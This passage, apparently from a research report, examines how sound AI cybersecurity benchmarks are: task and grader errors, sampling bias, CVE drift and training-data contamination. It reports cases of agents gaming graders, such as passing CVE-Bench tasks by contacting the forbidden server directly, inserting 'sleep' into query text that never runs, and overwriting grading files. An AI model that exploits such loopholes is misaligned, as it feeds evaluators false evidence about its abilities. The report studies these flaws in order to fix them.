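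Thorough automatic testing still misses some flaws. During the CyberGym tests, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed supposedly repaired programs, and these led the researchers to nine flaws that nobody had reported. Those flaws had been in the code for at least 969 days on average, even though Google's fuzzers test the projects continuously, so a catalogue based on the fuzzers' findings would have included none of them.

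Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then catching a second group and counting how many are already marked. The same method gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there are to find in software. When Wang and colleagues let two models search the latest versions of 431 projects, GPT-4.1 found seven new flaws and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. If the two searches were independent and all flaws equally easy to find, the total would be about 7 × 22 / 4, or 38, of which the models found 25. The true total is probably higher, because both models tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither model could ever find.

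A set can also omit flaws in the programs it already contains. For one payroll system, CVE-Bench lists CVE-2024-37831, an SQL injection in a page that handles payroll items, but AutoGPT got in through a different flaw in the login form. Zhu and colleagues consider the login flaw easier to find and exploit, since the login form is the first thing a visitor sees. Their experts had installed the application, studied it and written a working attack on it, yet the task was built around the flaw in the payroll page.

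When a grader accepts attacks through unlisted flaws, the score is closer to the share of applications that the agent can damage by any route. This is arguably the more useful figure, because an attacker needs only one way in. If a program has four flaws and an agent has an independent 10% chance of exploiting each, the agent's chance of exploiting at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the grader accepted only the one listed flaw, the score would be 10%. Nobody can calculate this difference for real programs, because that requires knowing how many flaws they have.

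An incomplete answer list can also make a model look worse than it is. In Airbnb's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find one known flaw in each body of code. It missed the flaw in nine cases but reported an average of five other problems each time. In one case, it missed a page that disclosed private messages but reported eight missing permission checks in related parts of the same service. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think many of these reports could be genuine, so they do not count unlisted findings as false alarms, and they describe their answer list as "incomplete by construction".

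### When a biased set is still useful

Supporters of fixed sets can reply that a biased set may still show which of two models is better, just as a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. Comparing models on the same tasks also reduces the effect of chance. Miller points out that if two models tend to fail the same tasks, much of the luck in choosing the tasks affects both equally. Suppose one model solves 50% of 40 tasks and another solves 30%. If each model had been tested on a separate sample of tasks, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 21 points. If they were tested on the same tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them task by task reduces the margin to about 15 points, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

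Comparing models task by task does not correct for the mix of flaws, however. Suppose one model exploits 80% of type A flaws and 20% of type B, while another exploits 50% of each. On a set that is 70% type A, the first model leads by 62% to 50%. If 70% of real-world flaws are type B, it trails there by 38% to 50%. The mix changes the first model's score but not the second's, so the error does not cancel when the two are compared. The ranking holds for every mix only if one model is at least as good as the other on every type, including types that the set leaves out.

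Models often appear not to meet this condition. The best model in CyberGym's main comparison reproduced 17.9% of the flaws, but the 11 models together reproduced 27.2%, so the others succeeded on roughly 140 flaws that the best one missed. Some of this gap is luck, since a second attempt by the best model would also have added some successes. Airbnb's records contain a clearer example. In three cases, GPT-5.5 read the file containing a well-known unsafe function call and reported nothing, while Sonnet 4.6 reliably recognised the same pattern. However, GPT-5.5 was better at noticing odd code and working out how it might be attacked. A set with many unsafe calls would therefore favour Sonnet 4.6, while a set with many subtle permission flaws might favour GPT-5.5.

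The form of the test may matter as well. Airbnb asked the models to find flaws either in the code change that introduced them or in the whole body of code just before the repair:

| Model | Reviewing the code change (40 flaws) | Searching the whole code (49 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5% to 67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2% to 73.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1% to 48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6% to 82.2%) |
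| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7% to 32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7% to 50.7%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but chance could explain the gap between them on either test. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri considered only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on code changes to be established. The results are a reason to be cautious about rankings from sets of this size, but they are weaker evidence that the order really reverses.

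Wang and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for rankings from fixed sets. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 at reproducing CyberGym's known flaws, and it also found about three times as many new ones in current software. They conclude that CyberGym is a "reliable proxy" for real-world ability. One pair of models is weak support for that conclusion, because the two rankings would agree half the time by chance. The new flaws were also in the same kind of software as the old ones, and the same sanitizers detected them. The result supports using CyberGym to predict which model will find more memory errors in open-source C and C++ programs, but it provides little evidence about web applications or Windows networks.

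A biased set can also establish a minimum number of flaws that a model can exploit. A model that exploits 18 flaws in V8 can exploit at least those 18, whatever the set leaves out, provided that the successes are genuine and the model did not remember the answers. This may be enough for a policymaker who wants to know whether a model has a dangerous ability at all. But turning this count into a minimum success rate requires more information. The model in the invented example scored 62% on a set that overrepresented its strengths, but its real success rate was 38%. A valid lower bound on the overall rate is *f* × *s*, which requires an estimate of the share of real flaws that could have entered the set.

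A low score does not set an upper limit on an agent's hacking ability. An agent that fails on all 40 flaws in a set may still succeed on a type that the builders excluded, or find an easier way into a program than the one they knew about. Low scores are therefore much weaker evidence that a model is safe than high scores are that it is dangerous. A developer relying on a low score needs a separate argument that the missing flaws are at least as hard as the ones in the test.

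## Are automatically built tasks as sound as hand-built ones?

A score is only worth generalising if it is right for the tasks in the set. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two ways it can be wrong. The task may be invalid, because agents without the relevant skill can complete it or agents with that skill cannot. The grader may also be wrong, because it passes an unsuccessful attempt or rejects a successful one.

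From these two tests they developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, including Cybench. Seven had faulty tasks and seven had faulty graders. One benchmark simulates an airline's service desk and includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. In a programming benchmark, agents could overwrite the files that graded them and score 100%.

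### Errors in CVE-Bench

The CVE-Bench group helped write the checklist and then applied it to its own set, in which experts had vetted every task. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes two main errors. One was in the grading of attacks that make a website send a request to a forbidden server. The grader checked whether the server had received a request but not where it came from, so agents could contact the server themselves. The group noticed this because an agent running on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at a difficult task. The forbidden server now accepts requests only from the website under attack, a change that affected three tasks.

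The other error affected nine tasks involving SQL injection. In one form of this attack, the attacker adds a command that makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the answer from the delay. CVE-Bench used to grade these attacks like the grader in Kang's example, by searching the database's log for the word "sleep." An agent could pass by putting "sleep" in a part of the query that the database never runs. Agents now have to extract data from a particular column.

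The first fix lowered agents' success rates by up to 10% and the second by up to 32.5%. Zhu, Jin and colleagues give the larger figure, rounded to 33%, "in absolute terms", which means percentage points, but they do not say whether the 10% is also in percentage points. Neither figure can be a percentage-point fall across all 40 tasks, because the first fix affected only three tasks (7.5% of the set) and the second only nine (22.5%). If both are percentage-point averages over the affected tasks, the first fix lowered the overall score by at most about 1 point and the second by at most about 7. Even 7 points would be a lot for a benchmark on which the best early agent scored 13% without descriptions of the flaws. Most of that agent's successes involved database access, so some may have been false.

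Zhu and colleagues also corrected several smaller errors. In two tasks, the grader had counted a failed login as a success. In the payroll task that AutoGPT solved through the login form, attackers could open the administrator's page without logging in. Three other tasks used the same version of one application, which contained all three flaws, so the group restricted each copy to keep the tasks separate. Sometimes the grader and the website started in the wrong order, which made results vary from run to run.

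These errors count against a common view of hacking tests. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that success in cybersecurity "reduces to a single executable check", such as a matching flag, and cites CVE-Bench as an example. Such a check is easier to write than a full set of tests for a programming task, as the paper says, but it can still test for the wrong thing. The forbidden server's check ran exactly as written and passed agents that had not attacked the website.

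Repeated attempts make such errors more damaging. Fan and colleagues built a system that rewrites an agent's instructions and tools after each failure. They tested it on a later version of CVE-Bench, v2.1, allowing up to 16 attempts per task and stopping at the first pass. If an agent had a 2% chance of a false pass on each attempt, its chance of at least one in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%. A system that learns from its failures could find a loophole even sooner.

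### Errors in expert-built patching tasks

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, measured how often experts make mistakes when isolating security fixes by hand. Their benchmark tests patching and covers 1,000 flaws published between 2015 and 2025 in Python, JavaScript and Go software. Developers often mix a security fix with unrelated changes, so four researchers, each with more than three years' experience, cut every fix down to the lines that remove the flaw. Eight senior experts then reviewed the results and revised 103 of them, or 10.3%.

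Only 230 of the 1,000 flaws became tasks that an agent can run. The team allowed up to two hours for each flaw. Public proofs of concept existed for 442 flaws, and the team got 192 of these to work. It tried to write proofs of concept from scratch for the other 558 and succeeded with 38. As in CyberGym, a proof of concept counted only if it worked before the fix and failed after it.

PatchEval's grader checks that a patch stops the attack and then runs the project's own tests to see whether the program still works. Patches by the model DeepSeek-V3 stopped the attack in 53 tasks but passed both checks in only 41. For GPT-4.1, the numbers were 51 and 43. Without the second check, DeepSeek-V3 would have ranked above GPT-4.1 instead of below it, although both gaps between the models are small enough to be luck. Wei and colleagues also tried using language models as judges, but found them unreliable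 because they overlooked errors that would stop the code from running and were misled by superficial similarities to the correct fix.

### Swapping parts between experts and agents

Luo and colleagues used PatchEval to compare expert-built tasks with those made by CVE-Factory, their system in which AI agents turn CVE entries into test packages. They left out 15 of PatchEval's 230 runnable tasks that did not work on their hardware, and had CVE-Factory rebuild the other 215 from the same starting information. This produced two versions of each task, each with its own environment, tests and fix. If both versions reproduce the same flaw, a part from one should work in the other.

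| Environment | Tests | Fix | Share of tasks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | Experts' | CVE-Factory's | 95.4% |
| CVE-Factory's | CVE-Factory's | Experts' | 96.1%, excluding tasks where CVE-Factory's tests were stricter |
| Experts' | CVE-Factory's | None | 54.9% |

The first row is good evidence that CVE-Factory can repair these flaws, because the experts' tests decided the result. The second is weaker evidence because Luo and colleagues excluded some tasks. They do not state how many, but they say elsewhere that CVE-Factory's tests were stricter in about 16% of cases, or 34 tasks. Excluding 34 would leave 181, and 174 out of 181 is 96.1%. If those were the numbers, counting the excluded tasks as failures would lower the result to 81%.

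In the third row, CVE-Factory's tests should have detected the flaw in the experts' unrepaired software, but did so in only about half of the tasks. Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to stricter security standards (16.0%) and to tests that need the whole system running when the experts had set up only part of it (29.1%). They describe the first figure as a share of the failures, but the two add up to 45.1%, exactly the share of all tasks that failed. If both are shares of all tasks, Luo and colleagues attribute no failures to faulty tests, which would be remarkable for 215 automatically written test suites.

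An AI judge that compared the two sets of tests gave a less favorable result, rating CVE-Factory's tests equal to or better than the experts' in 73.9% of tasks. The experience of Wei and colleagues is a reason to treat this result with caution, although their judges assessed patches, not tests.

The experts' version was not always better. One task concerns a JavaScript package that makes text safe to use in system commands on Unix and Windows. The official fix, which PatchEval uses, removes a dangerous character only in the Unix code. CVE-Factory's fix also covers Windows, and the official fix failed three of CVE-Factory's 24 tests because it does not. A model that copied the official fix would pass PatchEval but, according to Luo and colleagues, leave Windows users exposed.

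These results may not carry over to new flaws. The 215 tasks come from the minority of flaws that experts had reproduced, so they are probably easier than average. Their fixes had also been public, in some cases for years, so CVE-Factory's models may have seen them in training, which could explain part of the 95.4%. *PatchBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that patch vulnerabilities, warns that language models memorise security patches.

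### What reviewers found in recent tasks

CVE-Factory did worse on flaws from May to December 2025. It attempted 554 and reported success on 499. People then checked that each task used the real software, that its tests ran the attack, and that its fix repaired the faulty code instead of installing a newer version. They rejected 187 of the 499, for these reasons:

| Fault | Tasks | What is unsound |
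|---|---|---|
| Imitation of software that was unavailable | 42 | Task |
| Imitation of software that was available | 52 | Task |
| Tests that search the code for certain text instead of running the attack | 51 | Grader |
| A copy of the fix left where the agent can find it | 24 | Task |
| A reference fix that does not properly repair the flaw | 8 | Task |
| Tests that bypass the part of the application that users see | 5 | Grader |
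| Other faulty tests | 5 | Grader |

An automatically built task can pass every automatic check even if it only imitates the vulnerable application. If the agent building the task writes a small program with the described flaw, the attack works before the fix and fails after it, as the checks require. But the task is likely to be easier than the CVE it represents, because the agent under test does not have to find its way around a real application.

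Luo and colleagues traced most of the imitations and text-searching tests to decisions early in the process. For one CVE, the information-gathering agent called the "source program" "too complex" and chose to imitate it. Later agents accepted such decisions, and even the final reviewing agent sometimes defended them.

After the review, 312 sound tasks remained, or 56.3% of the 554 attempts. Luo and colleagues report 66.2%, "excluding objectively irreproducible cases", without giving the denominator. Their figure matches 312 out of 471, which excludes the 42 tasks with unavailable software, six that failed for outside reasons such as network errors, and 35 that failed because of limitations in CVE-Factory's own scripts. Those 35 flaws may have been reproducible, so leaving them out makes the system look better. Someone who wants to use the tasks without reviewing them needs the share of reported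 successes that were sound, which is 312 out of 499, or 62.5%.

A comparison with other sets shows that expert involvement does not guarantee a low error rate:

| Set | What reviewers checked | Number checked | Number with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval | Fixes trimmed by experts | 1,000 | 103 (10.3%) |
| CVE-Bench | Tasks built by experts | 40 | 9 to 15 (22.5% to 37.5%) |
| SEC-bench | Tasks built by AI agents | 200 | At least 17 (8.5%) |
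| CVE-Factory | Tasks built by AI agents | 499 | 187 (37.5%) |

The figure for CVE-Bench is a range because some tasks may have had more than one of the grading or access errors that its builders corrected. The reviewers used different standards, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The types of fault also differ. CVE-Bench's builders could repair its faulty tasks because each contained the real application and a working exploit, but a task built around an imitation has to be rebuilt or thrown away.

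SEC-bench's low figure probably reflects a stricter automatic filter. Its agents turned only 22% of the candidates into tasks, while CVE-Factory's scripts accepted 90% and left more of the sorting to people. SEC-bench's figure is also a minimum, because Lee and colleagues do not say how many bug reports they edited to remove the answer. They repaired the 17 faulty tasks by going back through each project's history from the official fix until they found a version where the attack worked and the patch stopped it.

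### Can an AI judge replace the reviewers?

Luo and colleagues also built an AI judge to detect these faults. The first version wrongly accepted 16 of 70 tasks, mainly because it relied on the justifications that earlier agents had written. For the second version, they added a list of ten kinds of fault to look for, worked examples, and an instruction to ignore those justifications. In a further check, this version agreed with human reviewers on all 500 CVEs.

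If those 500 were a random sample of new cases, the true rate of disagreement is very likely below 0.6%, since a higher rate would produce no disagreements less than 5% of the time. The rate at which the judge misses faulty tasks is less certain, because only the faulty tasks in the sample can be used to estimate it. The upper limit on that rate would be about 1.6% if 37.5% of the 500 were faulty, as in the earlier review, but about 14% if only 20 were.

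Luo and colleagues do not say how many of the 500 tasks were faulty, or whether any were used to design the new instructions. They had already reviewed 499 tasks, and if the 500 are largely the same ones, the judge may have done well because its instructions describe the faults that people had found in them. A test on new CVEs from another group would settle this. The result is still promising, because the first judge's errors had an identifiable cause and removing it seems to have worked.

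### What faulty tasks do to a score

Suppose a share *a* of tasks can be passed without the relevant skill, a share *b* cannot be passed at all, and a model solves a share *s* of the sound ones. If it takes every false pass on offer, its score will be

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *s*

If 10% of tasks are falsely passable, none are impossible, and a model solves 20% of the sound tasks, its score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks scores 82%. False passes therefore inflate scores most for weak models, when a tester might want to know whether a dangerous ability has appeared at all.

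Anyone who knows *a* and *b* can reverse the formula by subtracting *a* from the score and dividing by 1 − *a* − *b*. A score of 28% then becomes 20% again. The correction fails if models differ in how often they use the shortcuts. Two models that each solve 20% of the sound tasks would score 28% and 18% if one took every false pass and the other took none, a ten-point gap unrelated to hacking skill.

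Zhu, Jin and colleagues show that faulty tasks can make rankings much less certain. An earlier check of 500 tasks from a benchmark for writing database queries had found errors in 11.65% of the reference answers. The researchers assumed that such errors turn successes into failures as often as the reverse. When they combined this with ordinary sampling error, the system in first place could have belonged anywhere from first to 13th. Their assumption is probably too simple for hacking tests, where a loophole may produce many false passes and no false failures.

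### Where human checking helps most

Software can run routine checks to confirm that a reference exploit works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one, and that an agent that does nothing scores zero. It can also block the agent's access to the answers. These checks would catch many faults, but they would miss an imitation or an unexpected route to the forbidden server.

Results that don't make sense are worth checking first, and the checklist recommends trial runs to find them. If agents fail at easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only at hard ones, there may be a shortcut. A weak model's success exposed the error in CVE-Bench in this way. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve published machine-learning methods, also used pilot runs to find shortcuts, which the researchers then closed. An auditing agent, validated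 against human judgment, now inspects every run for attempts to game the score.

Reviewers can also concentrate on the kinds of task that go wrong most often. In CVE-Factory's recent tasks, 37.9% of SQL injection cases were false successes, often because the agents called the database code directly instead of attacking through the website. More than 75% of attempts involving access control or memory errors produced sound tasks.

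Checking the tasks a model passed is a more efficient way to show that it has an ability than checking a random selection of tasks. Suppose the model that scores 28% was tested on 1,000 tasks, and 100 of its 280 passes are false, so its true score is 18%. If reviewers check 100 random tasks, they will find about ten that can be falsely passed, and will estimate the share of such tasks at between about 5% and 17%. Subtracting this from 28% gives a true score between 11% and 23%. If they instead check 100 of the 280 passes, they will find about 64 genuine ones, which narrows the range to between 15% and 20%. However, each new model produces new passes to review, while the tasks themselves need checking only once.

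Reviewing only the passes cannot reveal successes that the grader missed or tasks that no agent could complete. A developer who cites a low score as evidence that a model is safe therefore needs reviewers to examine the failures. If a hand-built set has a reference exploit for each flaw, reviewers can concentrate on whether the grader missed a successful attack. Many tasks in a set like ExploitGym have no known solution, so reviewers would first have to establish that an attack is possible, which can take an expert longer than building a CVE-Bench task.

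## How quickly a set of vulnerabilities goes out of date

A set of vulnerabilities can be a good measure of AI hacking ability when it is built and a poor one two years later. People may start to disclose different kinds of flaw, so that the set no longer resembles the CVE catalogue, or attackers may switch to flaws that the set does not contain. Both are forms of drift. Even if nothing else changes, a set can lose its value through contamination, which happens when a model learns the answers from its training data. These changes happen at different speeds, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

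### The flaws that people disclose

More than twice as many CVEs were published in the first 47 weeks of 2026 as in all of 2025. The table adds up the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which come from the CVE Program's records.

| Year | New CVEs | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 | |
| 2021 | 19,862 | +39% |
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
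| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 21 November | 100,928 | +111% |

Forecasters did not expect so many new CVEs in 2026. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast a median of about 59,000 for the year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) later raised another forecast from 43,757 to 65,632, including 5,784 in October. The actual October total was 17,004.

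The counts vary by source. For 2020, the CVE Program (2021) reported 18,395 CVEs, 29% more than Epoch AI. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's data leave out flaws with numbers from earlier years, since they show only 621 CVEs for January 2020. For December 2025, Epoch AI has 5,432 CVEs, while Luo and colleagues counted 7,152. The growth rate also depends on which starting figure is used. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the NVD, states that submissions "increased 263%" between 2020 and 2025, which would mean 3.6 times as many. Using the CVE Program's figure for 2020, the 2025 total was about 2.6 times as high, so NIST may have meant that submissions rose to 263% of their 2020 level.

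A CVE's date is the day someone published the record, which can be years after the flaw became public. Epoch AI points out that the Linux developers gained the right to assign CVE numbers in February 2024 and then gave them to thousands of bug fixes. Help Net Security reports in *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) that the code-hosting site GitHub and the security company VulnCheck have been adding records for old flaws, so some of the growth in CVEs does not come from new discoveries.

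Changes at the NVD make it harder to tell whether the kinds of flaw have changed. Its staff used to try to analyse every CVE and add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. They processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. Since 15 April 2026 they have put the backlog aside and given priority to CVEs that meet certain criteria. They also no longer routinely add their own severity score when the submitting organisation has already supplied one. According to SQ Magazine's *CVE Statistics 2026* (2026), the NVD's details include the weakness type, so statistics on types now depend more on who fills in the labels. A benchmark builder who selects flaws by type or severity may get a different set in 2026 even if the flaws themselves are no different. CVE-Bench, for example, took only flaws rated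 critical, a rule that would exclude a flaw the submitting organisation rated 8.8 even if the NVD would have given it 9.1.

A good sample of vulnerabilities from 2024 would remain representative as the catalogue grew if the new flaws were of the same kinds in the same proportions. But there are signs that the mix has changed. According to Epoch AI's figures, the share of CVEs rated high or critical rose from 41% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, although changes in who does the rating could explain part of the rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is changing the types of flaw people find as well as how quickly they find them.

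Large suppliers may also make up a growing share of the catalogue. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft disclosed 642, nearly five times as many as in the previous July. If all of these were new CVEs, the two companies accounted for about 21% of that month's total, compared with about 12% a year earlier. Much of their software is closed-source, which CVE-Bench, CyberGym and LiveCVEBench all exclude. The share of disclosed flaws that could enter such a set may therefore be shrinking.

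### Flaws in AI tools and the make-up of LiveCVEBench

Luo and colleagues created LiveCVEBench, a continually updated set of patching tasks, partly to follow changes of this kind. The 190 tasks in its first release come from CVEs published between May and December 2025 and cover 74 weakness types. In 53 of the tasks, the software runs in two or more containers, such as one for a website and another for its database. By contrast, every runnable task in PatchEval uses a single container.

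About 10% of the tasks involve AI tools. Luo and colleagues mention LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, and say that flaws in such tools are common in the CVE catalogue. Seven of CVE-Bench's 40 flaws are in AI applications, so Luo and colleagues are wrong to say that existing benchmarks have none. The 10% figure doesn't show how common these flaws are in the catalogue, because the selection rules probably favoured AI software, much of which is written in Python. The rules gave a candidate 20 points if its software was in Python or ran on Node.js, 30 if a proof of concept was public, and minus 50 if it was in device firmware.

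The results show that the mix of flaws can affect a score. Across all the models, agents repaired an average of 46.6% of the flaws that let an attacker run operating-system commands, but only 10.8% of those that let an attacker insert program code. If builders replaced a tenth of the set, swapping command flaws for code flaws, the average score would fall by about 3.6 percentage points with no change in the models.

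The agent software can have a larger effect than that. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 42.3% of the flaws with the agent Terminus-2 and 27.8% with Claude Code. Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' standing instructions. Claude Code's instructions did not require models to test their repairs, so models tended to stop too early. Measuring drift by comparing scores from different years therefore requires keeping the agent software the same.

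### The flaws that attackers use

Attackers use only a small share of disclosed flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) counts 680 additions to it in 36 months, or about 19 a month. In July 2026, Business Standard reported that the catalogue showed no rise in exploited flaws despite the surge in discoveries. CISA added 30 in August, well above the average, but it had added 32 in March 2025, before the surge began.

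Other counts do show a rise. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from about 11 to about 18. Both sources may be right, because Google's figure seems to cover only flaws that became public during the period, while CISA adds flaws of any age. Attackers could be using more new flaws while the total that CISA adds each month stays about the same.

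*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck data showing that attackers exploit a stable share of CVEs, about 1.4%. Because the total number of CVEs has doubled, that share amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with 670 in 2025. Help Net Security's summary of a later FIRST forecast states that the share of flaws needing urgent action has held steady and that the work of patching them stays flat, but these cannot both be true while the total is growing quickly.

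If 1.4% is about right, a random sample of 40 CVEs has a 57% chance of containing no exploited flaw. Builders who want a set that represents actual attacks have to pick exploited flaws deliberately. Selecting by severity is a poor substitute, since about half of the CVEs in 2026 are high or critical. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that security teams should decide what to patch first using data on exploitation, the exposure of their own systems and the effect on their business. Benchmark builders could use at least the exploitation data. Luo and colleagues did so to some extent, giving a candidate 20 to 25 points for evidence from CISA, fewer than they gave for a public proof of concept.

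Flaws picked in this way need not be new. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that opportunistic attackers want easy money and avoid extra work unless they have to do it. Flaws that are several years old still let them run code on other people's servers, so they have little reason to look for new ones. He offers this as his best guess and gives no figures, but the reasoning is sound as long as many operators leave old flaws unpatched. A set of old flaws still under attack could therefore be a better guide to everyday crime than a random selection from last month's CVEs.

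Google's findings support only part of this argument. Its researchers attribute the rise in exploitation to faster attacks on high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", which is consistent with Sanabria's view that attackers mostly do without secret flaws. However, the rise they describe involves flaws that suppliers had recently disclosed and patched, not ones that had been public for years, so a set made only of popular older flaws would miss it.

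Attackers also seem to be getting faster. Business Standard quotes an adviser at the security company Recorded Future as saying that the average time attackers took to exploit a vulnerability fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. The true fall may be smaller. If each average covers vulnerabilities disclosed that year, the 2026 figure leaves out those that attackers had not exploited by July but will exploit later, which would raise the average.

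Faster attacks make the one-day setting more relevant than it was. Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to compare patches, software versions and public proofs of concept to work out how to exploit newly disclosed flaws. ExploitBench puts an agent in a similar position by giving it the patch. Testers can measure this ability with flaws that are a few months old, provided the model has not already been exposed to information about them, and can record how many hours the agent needs.

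### How far AI is responsible

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, quoted by Cornelißen, believes that AI-assisted searches account for most of the new CVEs, but the direct evidence is weaker. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with only 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Epoch AI notes Anthropic's claim in May that Claude Mythos Preview had helped identify over 10,000 high-severity or critical bugs. However, not all of these were public, and other researchers and companies also use AI tools.

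The timing fits only roughly. Epoch AI says that the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April coincided with a large jump in reports. In its monthly figures, CVEs went from 4,417 in February to 5,923 in March and 5,650 in April, then rose every month until October. The March figure could reflect earlier use of the model, as Epoch AI suggests, but the largest increases came in the summer and autumn.

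Reports from individual software makers are better evidence. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in 2026, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Chrome's director of engineering credits better AI models and Google's spending on using them. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs in one version of Firefox after its engineers connected Anthropic's models to their existing testing system.

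Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws. When a vendor finds a flaw itself and releases the fix with the announcement, the CVE count rises, but attackers gain little unless users are slow to update. This may be why AI has so far changed the list of disclosed flaws much more than the list of exploited ones.

If AI systems find most new flaws, a set refreshed from the CVE catalogue will increasingly consist of flaws that AI can find. Models would then tend to do well on the test, and the score would be weak evidence about the flaws that AI still misses. A developer whose model found a flaw might also have records of that work and train a later model on them. Builders could reduce both problems by recording who found each flaw and with what tools, and by reporting separate scores for flaws that people found without AI.

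### What models have already read

A model may remember the fix or exploit for a particular flaw from its training data, or it may know the project's code well enough to find the faulty part sooner. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, a paper on an AI tool that looks for vulnerabilities, cite an analysis of programming benchmarks in which models passed up to 4.9 times as many leaked tasks as unleaked ones. They conclude that public security benchmarks may reward memory, so they test their own tool by having it look for unknown flaws instead. However, the 4.9 figure is a maximum from ordinary programming tasks, and widely leaked tasks may also be easier or better known.

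Luo and colleagues found in LiveCVEBench that nearly every model did worse on flaws published after the model's release, the only exception being Claude Sonnet 4.5 running on Terminus-2. They concluded from the run records that the models may not have memorised exact fixes but were more familiar with the code in the earlier tasks. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit at step 6.4 on average for earlier flaws and at step 10.3 for later ones. GPT-5.1-Codex had started editing by step 6 on one earlier flaw. On a later one, it explored the code for 34 steps and ran out of time while struggling to set up tools to check its work.

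The slower edits show that the later tasks took the models more work, but they don't show why. Developers stop collecting training data well before they release a model. Lee and colleagues, who developed CTFusion, note that GPT-4.1's knowledge runs to June 2024, and OpenAI released it in April 2025. A model released in November 2025 after a similar ten-month delay could not have learned about any of LiveCVEBench's flaws in training, since the earliest date from May 2025. If such a model did worse on the later flaws, memory of the earlier CVEs could not explain the difference.

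Familiarity with the code is a better explanation, but it works only if the later flaws are in newer or less well-known projects, since a flaw published in December can be in a program that has been public for ten years. The selection rules could have produced this pattern by accident, because they gave extra points to flaws in projects not yet in the sample. If Luo and colleagues carried that bonus over from month to month, the later months would contain more obscure projects. The agreement between models does not show which explanation is right, because they all attempted the same tasks, and harder tasks in the later months would lower nearly all the scores.

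Lee and colleagues, who built SEC-bench, found no consistent gap. They tested two models on 15 flaws from before the end of each model's training data and 15 from after it:

| Model and task | Successes on 15 earlier flaws | Successes on 15 later flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, triggering | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, triggering | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, patching | 5 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, patching | 3 | 2 |

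The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), but the test was too small to rule out contamination. If a model succeeds about a third of the time, its scores on two groups of 15 flaws have to differ by about 34 percentage points to be statistically significant. Testers would need about 290 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%. The SEC-bench team sorted the flaws by when someone reserved the CVE number, which can be months before the details come out, so some of the "earlier" flaws may have become public only after the models' training data ended.

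CTFusion tried to measure memory more directly by repeating its test on old contest puzzles with an added instruction not to use any prior knowledge of the puzzle. Across two models, the number of solved puzzles fell from 49 out of 360 (13.6%) to 35 (9.7%). The paper takes this as a sign that much of the original success came from remembered or reconstructed solutions. If the two sets of runs are treated as separate samples, however, a fall of that size could still be chance. Models also cannot reliably ignore what they have learned, and a model that tries may hold back general knowledge of hacking as well as particular answers. The old puzzles may have exaggerated the scores, but they may not have changed the ranking, since the three models in the main experiment came in the same order on the old puzzles and in live contests.

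The largest gap so far is in OpenAI's test on newer V8 flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points lower on it than on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73 points lower. These drops are too large to be due to chance, and unfamiliar software cannot explain them because both tests use flaws in V8. However, the newer flaws could have been harder to exploit.

### Separating memory from drift and difficulty

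A model may score lower on newer flaws for three reasons. It may remember the answers to older flaws, the newer set may contain a different mix of projects and weakness types, or the newer flaws may be harder even within the same project and type. A single before-and-after comparison gives only the total difference, so it cannot show how much each cause contributes.

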